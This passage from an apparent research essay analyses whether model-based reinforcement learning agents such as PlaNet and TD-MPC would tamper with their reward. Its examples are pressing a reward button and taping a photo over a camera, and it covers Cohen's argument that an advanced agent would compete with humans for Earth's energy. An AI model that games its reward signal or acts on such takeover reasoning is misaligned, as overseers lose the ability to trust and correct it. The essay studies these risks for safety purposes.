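Freezing the reward model before the first press would prevent this, but the robot then couldn't learn about legitimate changes in the reward. Another option is to train the reward model only on data from a policy that never touches the button. This resembles a proposal that Everitt and colleagues discuss, in which the agent maximizes the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had acted.

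In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed that an agent treat rewards as evidence about a utility function. They also constrain its actions to remove the incentive to wirehead. In our example, such an agent could treat the 10 as evidence about the button and not about the value of pressing it. PlaNet's training has no such step, since it fits every recorded reward in the same way. In the later paper, Everitt and colleagues point out that learning the intended reward directly is difficult because the agent never observes it. The agent therefore can't learn from the data how tampered signals relate to that reward, so the designer has to specify the relation.

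The robot might also tamper with the reward's inputs, for instance by taping a photo of sorted parcels over its camera. Cohen objects that an agent using its current reward function would still do this. Everitt and colleagues' main answer is to compute reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. They require a reward function that can determine from this belief whether the agent has completed the task. Cohen thinks this solution works only if the agent already has a perfect model of its environment.

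PlaNet's reward model takes the latent state, a kind of belief, as input, but it is trained to predict the environment reward. If a separate sensor counts the parcels, the photo gets a reward of 0, and the reward model can learn this as long as the latent state keeps track of the tape. If the reward code uses the same camera, the photo gets a reward of 1. The reward model then predicts the reward correctly, so more training won't discourage the agent from using the photo.

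### Could a critic discourage tampering?

Byrnes holds that an agent like TD-MPC plans towards learned value instead of reward. If so, a critic trained on ordinary work may rate tampering below continuing to work. Suppose the button is three steps from the parcels and the robot has never pressed it. Walking there earns no reward, and the critic should value standing at the button at about 97, because the robot can walk back and resume sorting. A plan to walk to the button therefore scores about 94, compared with 100 for staying.

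The same critic learns from environment rewards, including tampered ones. If the parcels are beside the button, the first press gives the critic a target of $10 + 0.99 \times 100 = 109$. If the situation looks the same after the press and the actor's next action is also a press, the next target is about 118. Further training on the same recorded press can raise the estimate towards 1,000.

The critic therefore protects against tampering mainly until the first press. If exploration noise has a 1% chance of causing a press at each step, the chance of at least one press within 100 steps is about 63%.

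A person might refuse a drug because they foresee that it would change what they value. TD-MPC's planner can't account for a change like this, because its world model predicts latent states and not how training will change the critic. An agent whose model did predict changes to its critic might use its present critic to judge them and decide against tampering, as Turner expects of intelligent agents.

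### Cohen's assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth in order to protect its reward. Cohen's essay defends six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
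3. It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal.
4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

One objection to the first assumption, based on Turner's view, is that an agent that isn't trying to get reward may not form hypotheses about where reward comes from. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its rewards to find out what counts as success in each game and then pursue that.

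The reply is convincing for agents that have to learn new goals quickly from reward. But a person can learn how a game awards points without wanting to edit the scoreboard, and an agent could likewise use reward as evidence about the game without pursuing every source of reward. PlaNet doesn't make this distinction, because its planner treats a predicted reward of 10 the same whether it comes from parcels or a button.

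Cohen accepts that the third assumption may fail for an agent that has only seen chessboards, because a world consisting of a chessboard is a much simpler hypothesis than a world containing a computer that simulates chess. The simulated robots in the PlaNet and TD-MPC experiments are in a similar position, since their observations show joints or targets but not the code that computes reward. Cohen expects economically useful agents to model the real world, which includes the physical reward signal.

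He also grants that an agent has less reason to test if it cares only about the near future, because the test takes up more of that time. A three-step test takes up a quarter of PlaNet's planning horizon but only 0.3% of 1,000 steps. This deterrent to testing is weaker in TD-MPC2, whose critic counts rewards well beyond the planning horizon.

Strong penalties for departing from human behaviour, such as Dreamer 4's imitation penalty, may also make the second assumption false. Cohen expects such penalties to become much less useful once reinforcement learning generally outperforms people. Developers would then have a reason to weaken them.

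### Tests with other agents

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. After that, every reward the agent observes is about $10^{16}$, far more than it could earn by following the rules. The demonstration illustrates why tampering is rational for an agent that maximizes its reward signal. It doesn't address the harder question of whether a neural reward model would learn about such a tile from one visit.

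*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested PPO on two tasks where the agent could satisfy its own reward signal directly. The designers had capped the total return from that signal. The agents still ended their episodes with their needs satisfied and the task unsolved, although solving it would have brought more reward at every setting checked. Limiting the signal, as in the parcel example, may therefore not be enough to stop a reinforcement learning agent from tampering with it. When a modest penalty was added for resetting the signal, the agents worked on the task again.

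These agents tampered even though it was not the best way to get reward, so the result doesn't show that PPO produces reward maximizers. It fits the view that training reinforces whatever behavior has led to reward so far. A planner with an accurate model and a long enough horizon would choose whichever option yields more reward, so it would have solved the task in those experiments but would press the button in the room that has one.

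Researchers could test whether the parcel robot would tamper with its reward when it runs PlaNet or TD-MPC. They would add one recorded button press to the replay buffer, retrain the agent and measure how often it goes to the button from different distances. Repeating the test with the reward model frozen would separate the tampered signal's effect on the reward model from its effect on TD-MPC's critic.
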